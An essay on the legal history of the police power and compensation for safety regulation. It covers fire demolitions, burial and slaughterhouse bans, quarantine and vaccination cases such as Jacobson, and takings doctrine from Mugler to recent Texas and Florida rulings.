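If a city saves itself by destroying one person's property, it seems fair for the city to share the loss. The Supreme Court said in 1960 that the federal compensation clause exists to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, calls the moral obligation to pay for emergency destruction "very great" and attributes the lack of a remedy to governments' immunity from lawsuits. In 1952 two justices argued that the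 public should bear the loss of an oil terminal in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep it from the Japanese, but the majority relied on the old rule about fires and awarded nothing.

Judges often compared a demolished house to cargo thrown overboard in a storm. The comparison helps the owner of the house, because under the maritime rule of general average, the owners of the ship and the surviving cargo share the cost of what the crew threw away. Geary's lawyers suggested that if anyone had to pay Surocco, it should be the people whose property the demolition had saved.

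One argument against compensation is that the owner lost nothing, because the fire would have destroyed the house anyway. This holds if the house was already burning. If it was not yet burning, the argument depends on a prediction, and Shaw refused to reject a claim under the Massachusetts statute because of a prediction. He compared the house to one insured until noon. If that house is untouched at noon, the insurer owes nothing, even if the house burns soon afterwards. Likewise, an owner whose house was only in danger still had something to lose when the firewards arrived. The argument also fails for goods that the owner was carrying out of the door.

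The worry about timid officials is a stronger argument, but it supports only a rule that officials do not pay out of their own pockets, since the city can pay instead. In the Macon case, the Georgia court protected the officials but held that the public owed the owner compensation. Cohan calls that view erroneous because most courts have rejected it, although New Jersey's Court of Errors had reasoned similarly about New York's statute. Having to pay might make a city hesitate, but it would also give the city a reason to compare what it was destroying with what it hoped to save.

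Whitehead thought that compensation was a matter for the legislature because everyone in the district had faced the same danger, and it was a matter of luck whose property was destroyed and whose was saved. The fire reached the street by chance, but the mayor chose which buildings to blow up. Whitehead conceded that "strict equity" might require the people nearby to share the loss.

A more practical objection to compensation is its cost. Vattel warned that a state which paid for all the damage of war would soon exhaust its finances and invite endless false claims. But he thought the state should pay for property it destroyed deliberately as a precaution, such as a storehouse burned to keep it from the enemy. Blowing up a warehouse to make a firebreak looks closer to this than to accidental damage in battle. The risk of false claims may be one reason to treat goods differently from buildings,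 since it is hard to prove what was in a warehouse after it has been blown up.

The response to the Great Fire of London shows that a government could divide losses quickly when it wanted to. After the fire, many tenants still owed rent on houses that no longer existed, and some had to rebuild them. *An Act for erecting a Judicature for Determination of Differences* set up a court on the principle that everyone concerned should bear "a proportional share of the loss". The judges could reduce rents and order new leases of up to forty years, and they dealt with houses that had been pulled down as well as those that had burned. But they divided each loss only among people with an interest in that property, so the owners of houses that survived did not have to contribute.

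The case for compensation is strongest for people who, like the merchants, lost goods they could have saved, and weakest for the owner of a house already on fire. New York's statute nearly reversed this by covering buildings but not goods.

### Why a fire does not justify a building code

Lawyers used similar language about fire limits and emergency demolition, and Shaw thought that *salus populi* covered emergency demolition. But a city's power to blow up a sound house to stop a fire does not imply a power to tell people what to build with, because the defence of necessity depends on conditions that a building rule does not meet. When Bangor's officers took down Wadleigh's building, there was no fire or other imminent disaster, and Weston did not require one. He relied on the city's charter, the general benefit of the ordinance and the fact that owners could build in brick.

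The power to demolish a building in an emergency also ends with the emergency, and does not let officials stop the owner from rebuilding in wood. A fire limit bans rebuilding in wood for as long as the ordinance lasts, even for people whose buildings might never have caught fire. Its supporters therefore need evidence about the risk over many years and the cost of brick to everyone who has to use it.

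The New Jersey judges disagreed about the source of the emergency power, but neither view is enough to justify the bans on new wooden buildings. If Green was right that the power is a natural right of individuals, unconnected to sovereignty, it cannot show what a legislature may do. If the Court of Errors was right that New York's officials were exercising a public power, the same reasoning required the public to pay for the destroyed buildings, and cities did not pay owners when they banned new wooden ones. In *Private Rights and Public Power* (1997), a review of Novak's book, the historian Harry Scheiber describes urban fires as a special circumstance that provoked "the most extreme responses", and regards the everyday restrictions in the rest of the book as of a different order.

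Past fires can still help justify a building rule, as evidence of how quickly flames spread through wooden streets and how little an official can do once a fire has started. Parliament used the Great Fire this way when it required brick. That argument depends on what is likely to happen again, so it would be just as good if the lord mayor had pulled down all forty houses.

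## Offensive trades, burial grounds and epidemics

Bangor left its existing wooden buildings alone, and Parliament let owners of old powder magazines operate much as before. Burial grounds, slaughterhouses and offal works often got no such protection. Many had started lawfully at the edge of a town that later grew around them, and a few had a written promise from the government that they could stay.

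### A burial ground in New York

In 1766 the city of New York conveyed land to a group of Presbyterians for a yearly rent. They had to build a church on it or use it as a cemetery, and could never put it to private secular use. The city covenanted that they would enjoy the land without hindrance from the city or anyone else. In October 1823 the city passed a by-law that banned burials there, and the church sued for damages.

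The main question in *Corporation of Brick Presbyterian Church v. Mayor of New York* (1826) was whether the city had to pay for breaking its covenant. The New York Supreme Court did not decide whether the city could ban burials, because both sides agreed that it could.

Chief Justice Savage distinguished the city's role as a landowner from its role as a local legislature. It could make contracts and answer for them like any other landowner, but it was also responsible for public health and had "no power as a party" to make a contract that would control or embarrass its legislative duties. He therefore asked what would have happened if a private person had sold the land and the state legislature had then banned burials. The few English precedents conflicted. In 1683 judges had enforced a shipping contract even though Parliament had since prohibited the cargo, but under a rule reported in 1698,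 a statute cancels a promise to do what it forbids. Savage thought the later rule more rational. Under that rule, a private seller would have owed the church nothing, so the city owed nothing either.

He also pointed to changes in the neighbourhood. In 1766 the land was a common outside the inhabited part of the city, with a vineyard on one side, but sixty years later it was in the city centre. Nobody in 1766 had imagined that public health might require an end to burials.

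Savage added that leaving the church free to endanger other citizens' lives would be unreasonable. But the church was asking for money, not permission to bury people, and the city could have kept the ban and paid. The comparison with a private seller is also imperfect, because a private seller cannot pass the law that cancels the promise. A better argument for the result is that a city may put off a rule it needs if it owes damages whenever it regulates land it once sold.

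The same court heard a direct challenge to the ban a year later, in *Coates v Mayor, Aldermen & Commonalty of City of N.Y*. The city had sued for the $250 penalty after burials in churchyards there, including one that Trinity Church held under a royal grant of 1697. The defendants argued that the ban made a grant for burials alone worthless, whereas an ordinary owner who loses one use of land can turn to another.

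The judges accepted that the ban had this effect. But they reasoned that if that mattered, owners could escape regulation by dividing their property into narrow rights. Someone could grant a lot only for storing gunpowder, and the grant would protect the store even after hundreds of people had moved in around it. Anyone who buys land for a use that is harmless at the time must therefore accept the risk that the use will become dangerous as the population grows. The court also held that the city had not taken property, because it had only stopped a harmful use.

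State law let the city ban burials if it found this necessary, but the by-law did not mention such a finding. The court held that passing the by-law implied one, and it refused to let a jury reconsider the question. It also treated "necessary" as nearly the same as "expedient", a much lower standard than a mayor had to meet before blowing up a house in the path of a fire.

### The fertiliser works at Hyde Park

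Chicago's slaughterhouses produced more offal than the city could safely hold. In March 1867 the Illinois legislature gave the Northwestern Fertilizing Company a fifty-year charter to carry the offal away and turn it into fertiliser anywhere in Cook County south of a specified line. The company was already operating in a swamp with few neighbours, on land that became part of the village of Hyde Park.

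In 1869 the legislature gave the village wide powers over nuisances but told it not to use them against the company for two years. The village then banned anyone from carrying offal through it, including on the only railroad that reached the works. In January 1873 it had the crew of an offal train arrested, and each man was convicted and fined $50.

In *Fertilizing Company v. Hyde Park* (1878), the company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that its charter was a contract, and that the federal Constitution forbids states to pass laws impairing the obligation of contracts. Justice Swayne replied that courts must read such charters narrowly: "Silence is negation, and doubt is fatal to the claim." The charter allowed the company to make fertiliser but did not promise that it could continue for fifty years however bad the nuisance became. It also did not matter that the neighbours had moved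 towards the smell. The Illinois courts had found the stench intolerable for miles around, and Swayne thought the testimony fully supported them.

Justice Miller agreed with the result but not with most of the reasoning. The Court had often let states bargain away their right to tax, and he thought a state had a much better reason to make a limited contract for removing a nuisance from a crowded city. If the public later wanted to end the contract, he wrote, "let the entire community pay therefor". He voted for the village only because the company could move to another site south of the line.

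Justice Strong dissented. The company had been free to choose its site and had spent more than $200,000 on works there. He argued that if the legislature could make it move once, it could do so "a second, a third, a fiftieth time".

### Promises that a government cannot make

The New York and Illinois cases both support the principle that a government cannot bargain away its power over public safety. Savage denied that a city could make such a bargain, while Swayne found only that Illinois had not made one. The Supreme Court adopted the stronger rule in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), after Mississippi banned lotteries despite having sold a company a 25-year charter to run one. Chief Justice Waite held that no legislature can bargain away public health or public morals.

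The main reason for this principle is that legislators cannot foresee every danger later residents will face. If one legislature could exempt a business from safety laws for fifty years, the next three generations of voters might have no lawful way to protect themselves.

But the principle can also deter expensive investments that governments sometimes need private firms to make. Chicago needed somebody to deal with its offal, and a firm that might have to leave after a few years will charge more, spend less on its plant or refuse the work. Miller's suggestion reduces this problem by letting the government stop the nuisance but requiring it to compensate a company that had relied on a clear promise. Savage treated the power to regulate and the duty to pay as a single question, which made the church's case look weaker than it was.

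### The New Orleans slaughterhouses

New Orleans had been trying to move its slaughterhouses out of town since 1804. Lurie (2005), in *Reflections on Justice Samuel F. Miller and the Slaughter-House Cases*, counts at least 36 yellow fever epidemics there between 1796 and 1869, and at least eleven cholera epidemics after 1832. Eight boards of health had come and gone by 1847, while the butchers had become a powerful political bloc. According to Balkan, in *Revisiting the Slaughter-House Cases (1873)*, people feared another cholera epidemic in 1869 and blamed the disease on polluted water, into which the slaughterhouses dumped their waste.

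In March 1869 Louisiana's legislature ordered every existing slaughterhouse in New Orleans and the surrounding parishes to close, and moved the work downriver. It gave a company of seventeen people the exclusive right to run slaughterhouses in the area for 25 years. The company had to build one that could handle 500 animals a day and open it to every butcher. Butchers paid a dollar for each head of cattle and left the head, feet and entrails behind. A state inspector had to certify each animal before slaughter.

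The butchers claimed a right to practise their trade under the Thirteenth Amendment, which had abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, and the new Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to abridge the privileges or immunities of citizens of the United States. Their lawyer, John Campbell, was a former Supreme Court justice who had served in the Confederate government. He had also told the Louisiana courts that bribery had secured the act's passage.

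In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), the butchers lost by five votes to four. Miller wrote for the majority that they could still slaughter animals and sell their own meat, but had to slaughter in a particular place and pay a reasonable fee. In his view, a state plainly could decide where a large city slaughtered its animals. He thought nobody would have questioned the slaughterhouse monopoly if Louisiana had given it to the city of New Orleans, so the state could give it to a company. He also expected the company to enforce the rules better than officials would, because its profits depended on them. The act gave the company half the fines, much as New York had paid informers under its gunpowder laws.

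Miller read the two amendments as meant mainly to protect people freed from slavery, and held that protecting the right to pursue a trade remained the responsibility of the states.

Justice Field replied that only the act's rule on location and its requirement that animals be inspected protected health. If the company could slaughter animals downriver without endangering the city, so could other butchers under the same conditions. He called the health argument for the monopoly "a shallow one".

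Field was right that the monopoly itself did not make anyone healthier. The best defence of it is that one large site is easier to inspect and an exclusive right may persuade investors to pay for it. But the state could have got the same benefits by building the slaughterhouse itself or inviting competing bids. That makes the act generous to seventeen people, which is a good reason for voters to object to it but does not by itself show that the Constitution forbade it. Teaching American History's *The Slaughterhouse Cases* notes that later decisions have undermined Miller's reading of the Fourteenth Amendment, but that the case officially remains a binding precedent.

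Louisiana abolished the monopoly in a new constitution in 1879, before its 25 years were up, and the company complained that the state had broken its contract. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1884. Miller again wrote the opinion, this time applying the rule from *Stone*.

### Offensive trades in England

English local courts had been moving trades for centuries. Bowler and Brimblecombe (2000), in *Control of Air Pollution in Manchester prior to the Public Health Act*, explain that nuisance law could force even a lawful and necessary trade to close or move, which pushed offensive trades into particular areas. In 1785 Manchester's Court Leet, a local court of medieval origin, ordered the removal of a tobacco-pipe maker's works. In 1801 it fined eleven cotton mill owners the maximum of £100 each for their smoke, but then waived the fines to give them time to make improvements.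 Bowler and Brimblecombe attribute the town's lack of systematic prosecution to sympathy for industry.

Parliament tried to control such businesses before they opened. Section 64 of the *Public Health Act 1848* listed seven trades, including boiling blood, bones or soap, melting tallow and slaughtering animals. In districts under the act, nobody could establish one of these, or any other "noxious or offensive" business, without the consent of the local board of health. An offender faced a £50 penalty and another forty shillings for each day the offence continued.

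The board did not have to prove that a particular soap works would harm anyone. But existing works needed no consent, so their neighbours still had to show that they were a nuisance. Chemical works later came under the Alkali Act's emission limits.

The rules became stricter over the following decades. According to the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, a collection of medical officers' reports, an 1891 act banned new businesses in six trades in London, including bone boiling and manure making. New slaughterhouses could still open with the county council's approval. The *Public Health Acts Amendment Act, 1907* let local authorities make by-laws to reduce the harm from offensive trades, including businesses older than the act. It also replaced a vague reference to other offensive trades with a reference to trades the authority had declared offensive in a published order, so the owner of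 a new kind of business could find out in advance whether it needed consent.

### Quarantine and boards of health

People can carry an infection for days before they feel ill. Quarantine therefore keeps people, ships or goods apart for a time without first finding out which are infected. The name comes from the forty days that Italian ports once made ships wait.

American states ran their own quarantines, and some barred healthy people from entering infected areas as well as confining the sick. Such rules aim to keep a disease from reaching more people to infect. In 1898 Louisiana's board of health refused to let a French steamship land healthy passengers in a district under quarantine. The Supreme Court upheld the board's power in *Compagnie Française de Navigation à Vapeur v. Louisiana Board of Health* (1902), although two years earlier a federal court had struck down a San Francisco quarantine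 aimed at Chinese residents.

Boards of health could also remove a nuisance without a prior hearing, a power lawyers call summary abatement. *Summary Condemnation of Nuisances*, an article in the *American Law Register* for March 1891, collects the cases. Albany's board had a barn and some sheds pulled down, and New York's judges upheld its action. In Massachusetts, a board could order an oil refinery to stop work without first notifying the owner. The judge compared the order to an arrest, which also comes before trial.

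Most of the courts discussed in the article let owners contest the facts after officials had destroyed their property. The officials then had to prove that it was a nuisance, and they or the city had to pay if they could not. In Americus, Georgia, officials were about to destroy a mill pond when a flood destroyed it first. The judge thought it would be wrong to make a city hold a long trial while thousands of people were in danger, but a city that acted without one had to pay damages if it was wrong.

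Other courts deferred to the city. In 1849 Georgia's Supreme Court held that Savannah's council could conclusively declare rice growing within the city limits a nuisance, although a grower named Green had tried to prove that his rice did no harm. In *State v. Cadwalader* (1873), the Supreme Court of New Jersey treated a city's finding as conclusive so long as the city stayed within its powers and the constitution. The Americus rule seems better, because it lets officials act just as quickly but gives them a reason to check their facts.

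Courts were more careful about restrictions on people than on property. In *Boom v Utica*, the judges held that a city council that lacked the powers of a board of health could not move someone with a contagious disease without that person's consent. They reasoned that a sick person at home was not a nuisance.

Britain's Parliament first treated cholera as a passing emergency. The Health Foundation's *The Nuisances Removal and Diseases Prevention Act 1846* describes that act as temporary legislation that set out how to remove nuisances and gave the Privy Council more power to make rules against infectious disease. Parliament renewed and amended it in September 1848, as a new epidemic crossed Europe.

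Official directions printed in The Gazette told the local guardians of the poor to have filthy houses cleansed if they thought the appearance or "reasonable apprehension" of cholera made it necessary, so they could act before there was a case. Under section 60 of the *Public Health Act 1848*, by contrast, a local board needed a certificate from its officer of health or two medical practitioners before it could order an owner to clean a house. It also had to give the owner written notice. But the Health Foundation's *Public Health Act 1848* points out that the new General Board of Health in London could not compel local boards to carry out the act.

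### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

In 1902, as smallpox spread in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered all residents to be vaccinated or revaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused because he and his son had reacted badly to earlier vaccinations. The penalty was a five-dollar fine, and the law did not allow officials to vaccinate him by force.

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan wrote that liberty could not exist for everyone if each person could use their body or property regardless of the injury to others. Harlan thus extended the old *sic utere* rule about property to the body. A court could strike down a health law if it had no "real or substantial relation" to public health or safety, or if it plainly violated constitutional rights.

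Jacobson offered to prove that some doctors thought vaccination was useless or spread other diseases. Harlan replied that most people and high medical authority believed the opposite, and that the legislature could choose between the two theories.

He also wrote that officials could not act arbitrarily or go far beyond what public safety reasonably required, and that a court could protect someone whose health would make vaccination "cruel and inhuman". Jacobson did not qualify because he had described his past reactions but had not offered to prove that he was unfit for vaccination at the time.

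Later judges relied on *Jacobson* in cases with no outbreak. In *Zucht v. King* (1922), the Court let San Antonio exclude unvaccinated children from school, although the pupil who sued alleged that nothing at the time called for the rule. *Jacobson* had concerned a five-dollar fine for refusing vaccination, but Holmes cited it in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) to uphold the forced sterilisation of Carrie Buck, whom Virginia officials had labelled feeble-minded.

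### Jacobson since the Covid-19 pandemic

Early in the pandemic, some courts read *Jacobson* as a special rule for emergencies. In April 2020 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on it to let Texas halt most abortions as non-essential procedures. Other courts used it to uphold mask rules and stay-at-home orders.

The Supreme Court took a different approach in November 2020, when it blocked New York's limits on worship in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. The state had capped attendance at ten or 25 people in areas with many infections, while letting some shops there admit more. The Court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding judicial test, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, argued that *Jacobson* had never suspended the Constitution in emergencies. In his view, Harlan had applied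 much the same lenient test that courts use for ordinary laws, and the case had concerned a small fine.

Vaccine mandates have generally fared better in court. In October 2021 the Court voted six to three not to block Maine's mandate for health workers, some of whom objected on religious grounds. In 2025 an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld a mandate for employees of the Los Angeles school district. The employees argued that Covid vaccines, unlike the smallpox vaccine, protected the recipient without stopping transmission. The judges held that the mandate was valid if officials could reasonably have concluded that the vaccine would protect public health. This standard goes further than Harlan's argument about injuring others, because it could cover a rule that mostly benefits the person vaccinated.

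Some health orders failed because the wrong body had issued them. In October 2020 a closely divided Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had used to close businesses, because it gave the governor the legislature's police powers. In January 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, finding that Congress had probably not given the workplace-safety agency that power. Neither decision prevented a state legislature from passing such rules itself.

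### Evidence of danger and mistaken science

Courts generally required the least evidence from officials when a rule applied to everyone. New York did not have to prove that any grave was dangerous, and Harlan did not make Massachusetts prove that vaccination worked. When officials acted against one owner, courts more often required proof, as they did of the stench at Hyde Park. The likely reason is that a general rule affects many voters, who can complain to the people who made it, while a single owner may have only a judge to turn to. The size of the danger does not explain the difference, since smallpox is far worse than a smell.

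Much of the medical evidence was mistaken. Many doctors thought foul air from decaying matter caused fevers and cholera. New York's burial ban followed an 1822 outbreak of yellow fever that some blamed on Trinity's graves, but mosquitoes spread the disease. Cholera spreads mainly through water contaminated with human waste, so whitewashing a house does little to stop it. During the 1848–49 epidemic, London's authorities flushed sewers into the Thames to get rid of the smell, although many Londoners drank from the river.

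Some rules helped anyway. Flooded rice fields can breed the mosquitoes that carry malaria, so Savannah's ban may have protected people for a reason nobody knew in 1849. Keeping slaughterhouse waste out of New Orleans's drinking water was also worthwhile, even though the waste was not the source of the city's cholera.

Requiring more proof would not have caught most of these mistakes, because the doctors giving evidence often shared them. When the science is uncertain, it makes more sense to choose measures that would help under several theories and can be reversed if the theory behind them turns out to be wrong. The judges in *Coates* described New York's by-law as suspending burial rights rather than destroying them, and the city could have reopened its churchyards, whereas Virginia could not reverse Carrie Buck's sterilization.

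## How courts limited the power

Courts upheld most safety rules, but they did not uphold every rule that was called a safety measure. They struck down some because the city had no authority to make them, and others because they applied to some people but not to others who posed the same danger. In other cases, they upheld the rule but required the government to pay compensation.

### The hay presses of Hudson

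In the 1830s an arsonist destroyed a building used for pressing hay in Hudson, New York. A city ordinance banned new wooden buildings of this kind, and the city obtained an injunction to stop the owners from rebuilding. The New York Court of Chancery lifted the injunction in *Mayor of Hudson v. Thorne* (1838).

Hudson's main problem was its charter. A city has only the powers that the legislature gives it, and the chancellor found that Hudson's council could stop dangerous manufactures but could not ban wooden buildings or limit their size. Three years earlier, Chief Justice Weston had read the words "good order" in Bangor's charter as allowing that city to ban wooden buildings, so a city's powers depended heavily on how broadly a judge read its charter.

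The council could not rely on its power over dangerous trades either, because by-laws had to be reasonable. Other people in Hudson already had hay presses, some in the same district, and the council meant to let them keep using them. The chancellor held that it could not permit one person to run a dangerous business and forbid another "who has an equal right" to it. He did not decide whether a properly drafted ban on hay pressing itself would have been valid.

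This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Bangor's fire limits, which also exempted existing buildings. Such exemptions protect money that owners have already spent, and the danger shrinks as old buildings wear out. Hudson could have argued that these owners had no building left to protect after the arson. But hay is as flammable in an old shed as in a new one, and the exemption protected the remaining hay pressers from new competitors. The chancellor's objection is strongest when exempt businesses can continue indefinitely, because the town then loses competition while most of the danger remains.

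### Class legislation

Judges called a law that favoured or burdened some people without a public reason "class legislation". In *The Constitution Besieged* (1993), the political scientist Howard Gillman argues that hostility to such laws explains much of how courts used the police power. In his account, judges had inherited from the age of Andrew Jackson a belief that government should stay neutral between competing groups, and were not simply defending free markets. They therefore accepted heavy regulation that served everyone but rejected even mild regulation that seemed to help one group at another's expense. The best-known later use of these limits is *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a cap on bakers' working hours.

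Gillman's account helps explain why safety laws usually survived, since a fire or an epidemic threatens everyone. But nearly every safety law burdens one group more than others. Gunpowder limits fell mostly on powder merchants, yet nobody considered the limits class legislation for that reason.

Courts asked whether the people a law singled out differed from others in a way that mattered to its purpose. In *Barbier v. Connolly* (1885), the Supreme Court upheld San Francisco's ban on washing and ironing in public laundries at night within part of the city. Justice Field wrote that a law with a public purpose could be limited in scope if it "affects alike all persons similarly situated". Laundries needed constant fires, so the city could treat them differently from shops.

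### The test in Lawton v. Steele

New York banned nets in certain waters to protect its fish. It declared any net found there a public nuisance and told its game protectors to destroy it on the spot. An officer named Steele destroyed some nets near the eastern end of Lake Ontario, and their owners sued.

The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Lawton v. Steele* (1894). Justice Brown wrote that a state using its police power must show that the interests of the public generally, and not those of a particular class, require it to interfere. The state must also show that its means are reasonably necessary for the purpose and "not unduly oppressive upon individuals".

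Preserving fish was plainly a public purpose, so the case depended on whether an officer could destroy the nets without a court hearing. The nets were worth about $15 each, and a hearing would have cost much more. An owner who had not broken the law could still sue for their value. Brown thought it would be dangerous to let an officer destroy something valuable, such as a smuggler's ship, in the same way. Chief Justice Fuller dissented because a fishing net is harmless in itself and the owner could have used it lawfully elsewhere.

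Brown's test considers the burden on the owner as well as the public purpose. But it did not require New York to show that no milder measure would work, and the state could have saved its fish by impounding the nets until a hearing. Recent right-to-compute laws, which protect people's use of computers, require a much closer fit between a restriction and its purpose. For ordinary economic regulation, federal courts have become more deferential to legislatures since 1937. They now apply "rational basis" review, upholding a law if the legislature could rationally have thought it would help.

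### Laundries and a quarantine in San Francisco

Another San Francisco ordinance, passed in 1880, required anyone running a laundry in a building not made of brick or stone to get the consent of the city's board of supervisors. The city had about 320 laundries, of which about 310 were wooden and about 240 belonged to Chinese residents.

Yick Wo had run a laundry in the same wooden building for 22 years. The fire wardens had inspected it and found his stoves and other equipment safe. The supervisors still refused him consent, and he went to jail when he did not pay a ten-dollar fine. They had also refused about 200 other Chinese owners, but had allowed about 80 non-Chinese owners to work in similar buildings and turned down only one non-Chinese applicant.

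In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Yick Wo's release. Justice Matthews wrote that even a law that is fair on its face is invalid if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". He also objected to the ordinance itself because it let the supervisors refuse consent for any reason or none. A licensing rule without standards makes discrimination easy to hide, since a refusal based on race looks the same as one based on fire risk. Yick Wo could prove his case only because the totals of permits granted and refused were so lopsided.

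A similar case arose in 1900. After several deaths that doctors attributed to bubonic plague, San Francisco's board of health quarantined about twelve blocks of Chinatown, where more than 10,000 people lived. Jew Ho, a grocer inside the quarantine line, sued because the board had drawn it to leave out neighbouring buildings whose occupants were not Chinese.

In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), Judge Morrow of the federal circuit court ordered San Francisco's board of health to end its general quarantine. He found that the board was enforcing it only against Chinese residents. He also thought it would make an epidemic worse, because it shut thousands of healthy people in with the sick and let them mix. Morrow still allowed officials to isolate infected houses, which was the normal practice.

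Morrow also said that, on the evidence he had heard, he would have concluded there was no plague in San Francisco. He was wrong, and more than a hundred people had died of it by 1904. His decision was still sound because it did not depend on this opinion. If plague was present, confining everyone together was a poor way to contain it, and the infection would not have stopped at the houses of white residents. A judge who cannot settle a medical dispute can often still see that a rule makes little sense even if the officials' medical claims are true.

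### Existing property: Wynehamer and Mugler

An equal and well-designed rule can still ruin someone who relied on the old law. In 1855 New York banned nearly all sales of liquor, including liquor that dealers already owned when the ban took effect. In *Wynehamer v. People* (1856), New York's highest court reversed a tavern keeper's conviction for selling liquor, holding that the act deprived owners of property without due process of law. A dealer who could neither sell his stock nor keep it for sale had lost nearly all its value. The court accepted that the legislature might ban the sale of liquor acquired later, but it struck down the act for not distinguishing that liquor from existing stock.

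Thirty years later, in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court gave owners less protection. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, three years before the state adopted prohibition in its constitution. The parties agreed that the building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 for any other use. Justice Harlan held that the state did not have to pay Mugler the difference. He reasoned that Kansas had never promised to leave its liquor laws unchanged, and that Mugler still owned the building and could use it for anything lawful.

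Mugler also claimed a right to make alcoholic drinks for himself. According to Daniel Rodriguez's *The Power to Govern Men and Things*, Harlan accepted that the state could not control private behaviour that harmed nobody else, but thought the general use of alcohol contributed to disorder, poverty and crime. He left it mainly to the legislature to decide which measures were needed, but courts would step in if a supposed safety law had no "real or substantial relation" to safety. Harlan reused those words in *Jacobson*.

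*Wynehamer* protects stock that people bought while it was lawful, but a legislature can do the same by giving dealers time to sell it. A delay helps a brewery much less, because its value depends on years of future brewing. If Kansas had owed Mugler that value, it would have had to buy out every brewer before it could ban the trade. *Mugler* spares the state that expense by leaving the loss with the brewers, including those who had good reason to think their business was lawful.

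### Cooley, Tiedeman and Freund

Three legal treatise writers tried to define the limits of the police power. Thomas Cooley, a judge on Michigan's highest court, gave the power a broad purpose in his *Constitutional Limitations* (1868). That purpose included setting rules of "good manners and good neighborhood" that let each person enjoy their rights without interfering with others'. Cooley found the limits elsewhere in the constitution. A legislature had to govern by general rules and could not use regulation as a pretext for taking away rights.

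In his *Treatise on the Limitations of Police Power* (1886), Christopher Tiedeman defined the power as no more than enforcement of the *sic utere* rule. He would have let the state require a fixed distance between powder magazines and houses. But he thought the state could not punish private vice, and he opposed a general ban on selling liquor because the harm came from the buyer's own decision to drink.

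In *The Police Power* (1904), Ernst Freund defined the police power as the power to promote public welfare by restraining and regulating the use of liberty and property. He divided its subjects into three groups: safety, order and morals, where nearly everyone accepted regulation; the production and distribution of wealth, where regulation was open to debate; and moral, intellectual and political movements, which were exempt. He agreed with Shaw that the state owes compensation when it takes property because the property is useful, but not when it restricts property because the property is harmful.

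In *The Police Power in Our Republic's First Century*, Rodriguez lists all three authors as broadly consistent with an ambitious view of government. That description fits Freund well, but Tiedeman wrote his book to resist such a view. The three mostly agreed on safety, and none doubted that a state could restrict a business that endangered its neighbours. They disagreed mainly about laws with other purposes.

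### When a safety rule requires compensation

Freund's distinction between useful and harmful property did not settle a dispute over coal in Pennsylvania. In 1878 a coal company sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyer gave up any claim for damage. In 1921 the state banned mining that would make houses sink. The Mahons, who then owned the house on the land, tried to stop the company from mining beneath it.

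In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court ruled for the coal company. Justice Holmes wrote that a regulation which "goes too far" is a taking. The Pennsylvania law made some coal commercially impossible to mine, which he considered almost the same as confiscating it. He saw little public danger in damage to one private house, and the company had protected the Mahons' safety by warning them before it dug. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that a ban on a dangerous use is not a taking. In 1987, the Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania law by five votes to four. That law protected the public more broadly and required the companies to leave only about two per cent of their coal in the ground.

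David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later South Carolina banned him from building houses on them. The trial court found that the ban made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), Justice Scalia held that a state which removes all economic use of land must pay the owner, unless existing rules of property and nuisance already forbade what the owner wanted to do. He gave the example of a nuclear power station found to stand on an earthquake fault, whose owner would get nothing for having to remove it. The state could not avoid paying Lucas by describing his houses as harmful, since a legislature can describe almost anything that way.

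South Carolina eventually paid about $1.5 million for Lucas's lots and then sold them for development, which suggests it thought the building ban was worthwhile only when Lucas bore the cost.

The Supreme Court of Texas' *The Commons of Lake Houston, Ltd. v. City of Houston* (2025) summarises the three main federal tests for a regulation:

- A rule that makes an owner accept a permanent physical intrusion, such as a cable company's equipment on a building, is a taking.
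- A rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, subject to the exception for nuisances and other existing limits on the property.
- For other rules, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Lawyers call this the *Penn Central* test, after a 1978 case about New York's Grand Central Terminal.

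Most safety rules fall under the *Penn Central* test, and owners usually lose. A merchant who must store gunpowder in the public magazine still owns the powder, and a landowner who must build in brick still owns the lot. The *Lucas* rule also protects goods less than it protects land. Scalia wrote that owners of goods ought to know that a new regulation might make those goods impossible to sell.

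A safety rule can be a valid use of the police power and still be a taking of property. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, the city required new houses in floodplains to stand at least two feet above the expected level of a 500-year flood. The old minimum was one foot above a 100-year flood. A developer said the change raised the required height by an average of 5.5 feet and left 557 of its 669 lots unusable. The court of appeals threw out the developer's claim because the ordinance was a valid use of the police power. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed, holding that the ordinance could be a taking even if it was valid, and sent the case back for trial. It applied the Texas constitution but relied heavily on federal decisions.

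Owners still win compensation under the *Lucas* rule. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review a Florida ruling that the city of Marathon had taken land by regulating it. According to Inverse Condemnation (2026), a blog on property law, the city had argued that the land kept significant value for recreation and through transferable development rights. A trial court will now decide what the city owes.

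### The dispute over a police-power exception

Some federal courts hold that the government never owes compensation for property it damages under the police power. Their recent cases mostly involve police raids. In 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, fired tear gas into Amy Hadley's house while looking for a fugitive who had never been there. She put the damage at $16,000 or more. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held in 2025 that the Constitution does not require payment for damage from a lawful search warrant. In another case, it held that the constitutional guarantee of compensation did not apply when Chicago seized cars over unpaid parking tickets. Inverse Condemnation called that ruling "just plain wrong".

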